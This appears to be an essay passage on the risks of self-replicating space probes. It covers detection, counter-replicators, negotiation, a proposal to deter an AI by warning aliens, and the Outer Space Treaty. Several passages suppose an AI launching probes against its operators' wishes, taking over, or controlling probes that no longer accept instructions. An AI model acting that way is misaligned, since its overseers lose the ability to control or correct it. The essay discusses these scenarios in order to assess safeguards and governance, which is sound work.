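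In *From AI to distant probes*, Vinding (2024) imagines advanced AI probes that secretly watch less developed civilisations. They take most interest in civilisations approaching their own level of technology, partly to keep control. Such probes might protect Earth from berserkers or stop it from launching dangerous replicators of its own. But people could hardly tell whether the probes were protective or hostile. Any probe strong enough to stop a berserker could also do as much damage as one, so Earth's safety would depend on the probes' goals, which can drift.

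Baum and colleagues recommend that we avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation, in case aliens decide to stop us early. Launching self-replicating probes would make us look like one. But nobody knows whether any aliens are close enough to notice, so this is a weak reason not to launch, much weaker than the danger to Earth from its own probes.

### Detection, negotiation and counter-replicators

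Astronomers should be able to detect a growing factory on an asteroid fairly early. A 100-tonne factory in the middle of the belt needs about 33,000 square metres of solar cells to double every year, which is about 4% of the cross-section of an asteroid a kilometre across. After five doublings, the area of the cells would exceed the whole cross-section. Astronomers who regularly measured the asteroid's brightness and colour would probably notice the change, when the factory had only about 3,200 tonnes of machinery.

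The probes could hide more easily if each moved to a different asteroid. A 4% change in brightness could pass for natural variation, since asteroids brighten and dim as they rotate. Astronomers would then have to watch more than a million asteroids, or monitor the cargo and radio traffic between them. Chips would be easier to track for as long as they came from Earth.

Early detection is useful only if someone can act quickly. After five doublings there would be 32 factories, and 32 spacecraft might be enough to disable them. If building and sending the spacecraft took ten years, there would by then be nearly 33,000 factories. A civilisation that launches replicators should therefore have interceptors ready before the seed leaves.

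If the probes were too numerous for that, the defenders could build replicators of their own to destroy them. Suppose both populations double every year and each defender also destroys h probes a year. If there are N₀ probes and D₀ defenders at the start, the number of probes after t years is

N(t) = 2^t × (N₀ − h × D₀ × t/2).

If 1,000 probes face one defender at the start, and the belt runs out in 44 years, each defender would have to destroy at least 46 probes a year. With 100 defenders at the start, one probe per defender every two years would be enough. The formula is optimistic because it assumes that defenders always find their targets and that the probes don't fight back.

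Self-replicating defenders would create a new danger even if they defeated the probes. After 44 doublings, a single defender would have about 18 trillion descendants, all armed and able to copy themselves. They would need a generation limit or some other way to stop copying, and it would have to work better than the one on the original probes. Factory-built interceptors that can't copy themselves would be much safer, provided that the civilisation starts building them early enough.

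Capturing a probe could reveal its weaknesses. The civilisation that launched the probes would have an advantage in finding them because it designed the original. Centauri Dreams notes that a probe from another star might be difficult to reverse engineer because of the gap in technology.

Negotiation requires a party that can make an agreement and keep it. A probe with a fixed design may have no way to change its behaviour in response to an offer. An AI that controls its probes could negotiate, but people would have little to offer once it could make its own chips. Yudkowsky also doubts that people could buy sunlight from a superintelligence.

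An alien probe would be easy to talk to. Tipler, quoted in Centauri Dreams, says nobody would have to guess which radio frequency the other species used. But Baum and colleagues warn that a message could contain something like a computer virus, or persuade people to build a dangerous device.

*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes using aliens to deter an AI on Earth. People would send a message warning other civilisations about the AI, which could slow its expansion and so reduce what it would gain from taking over. The message would also ask those civilisations to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well. An AI that expected to meet them might then have a reason to keep humanity alive.

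This would work only if the AI believed that aliens existed, would get the warning in time and would act on it. If the nearest aliens are millions of light years away, any punishment would take millions of years to arrive. The message might also attract hostile listeners, although Earth has already been sending out signals for a century. Sending the message is cheap, but much less dependable than keeping control of the probes' chips.

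### What space law covers

No treaty deals specifically with self-replicating machines. The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and three of its articles are the most relevant.

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to appropriate the Moon, asteroids or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or in any other way. The United States and a few other countries interpret this as allowing companies to own the material they extract. Under that interpretation, the owner of self-replicating machines could use them to mine every asteroid, leaving nothing for anyone else, without ever claiming territory.

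Article VI makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision". This is probably the most useful provision, because a government would struggle to explain how it was supervising a probe that no longer accepted instructions. The article doesn't specify how closely a government must supervise, or whether it must approve every copy. If an AI launched probes against its operators' wishes, the government might still be responsible but be unable to stop them.

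Article IX requires countries to show due regard for the interests of others and to consult them before activities that might cause harmful interference. It also requires them to avoid adverse changes to Earth's environment, but only those caused by bringing in extraterrestrial matter. That would seem to cover an asteroid that fell on a city. If collectors blocked sunlight from 1.5 million km away, other countries would have to rely on the vaguer duties of due regard and consultation, because the collectors would bring no matter to Earth.

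The planetary protection policy of the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, gives more detailed guidance on contamination. It sorts missions by destination and by whether they will return to Earth. Its purpose is to keep Earth's microbes away from places where they could interfere with the search for life, and to protect Earth from anything that spacecraft bring back. Missions to many asteroids face few or no requirements, so a sterile probe could follow the policy while turning an asteroid like this into thousands of copies of itself. The policy isn't legally binding, although space agencies use it to help meet their duties under Article IX.

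*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the allocation of newly valuable resources beyond Earth as one of the problems that still need norms, laws and institutions. Governments could begin without a new treaty. They already license launches and satellites, and could require a replicator's owner to get approval for each generation, report every copy and pay for interceptors before the first launch.
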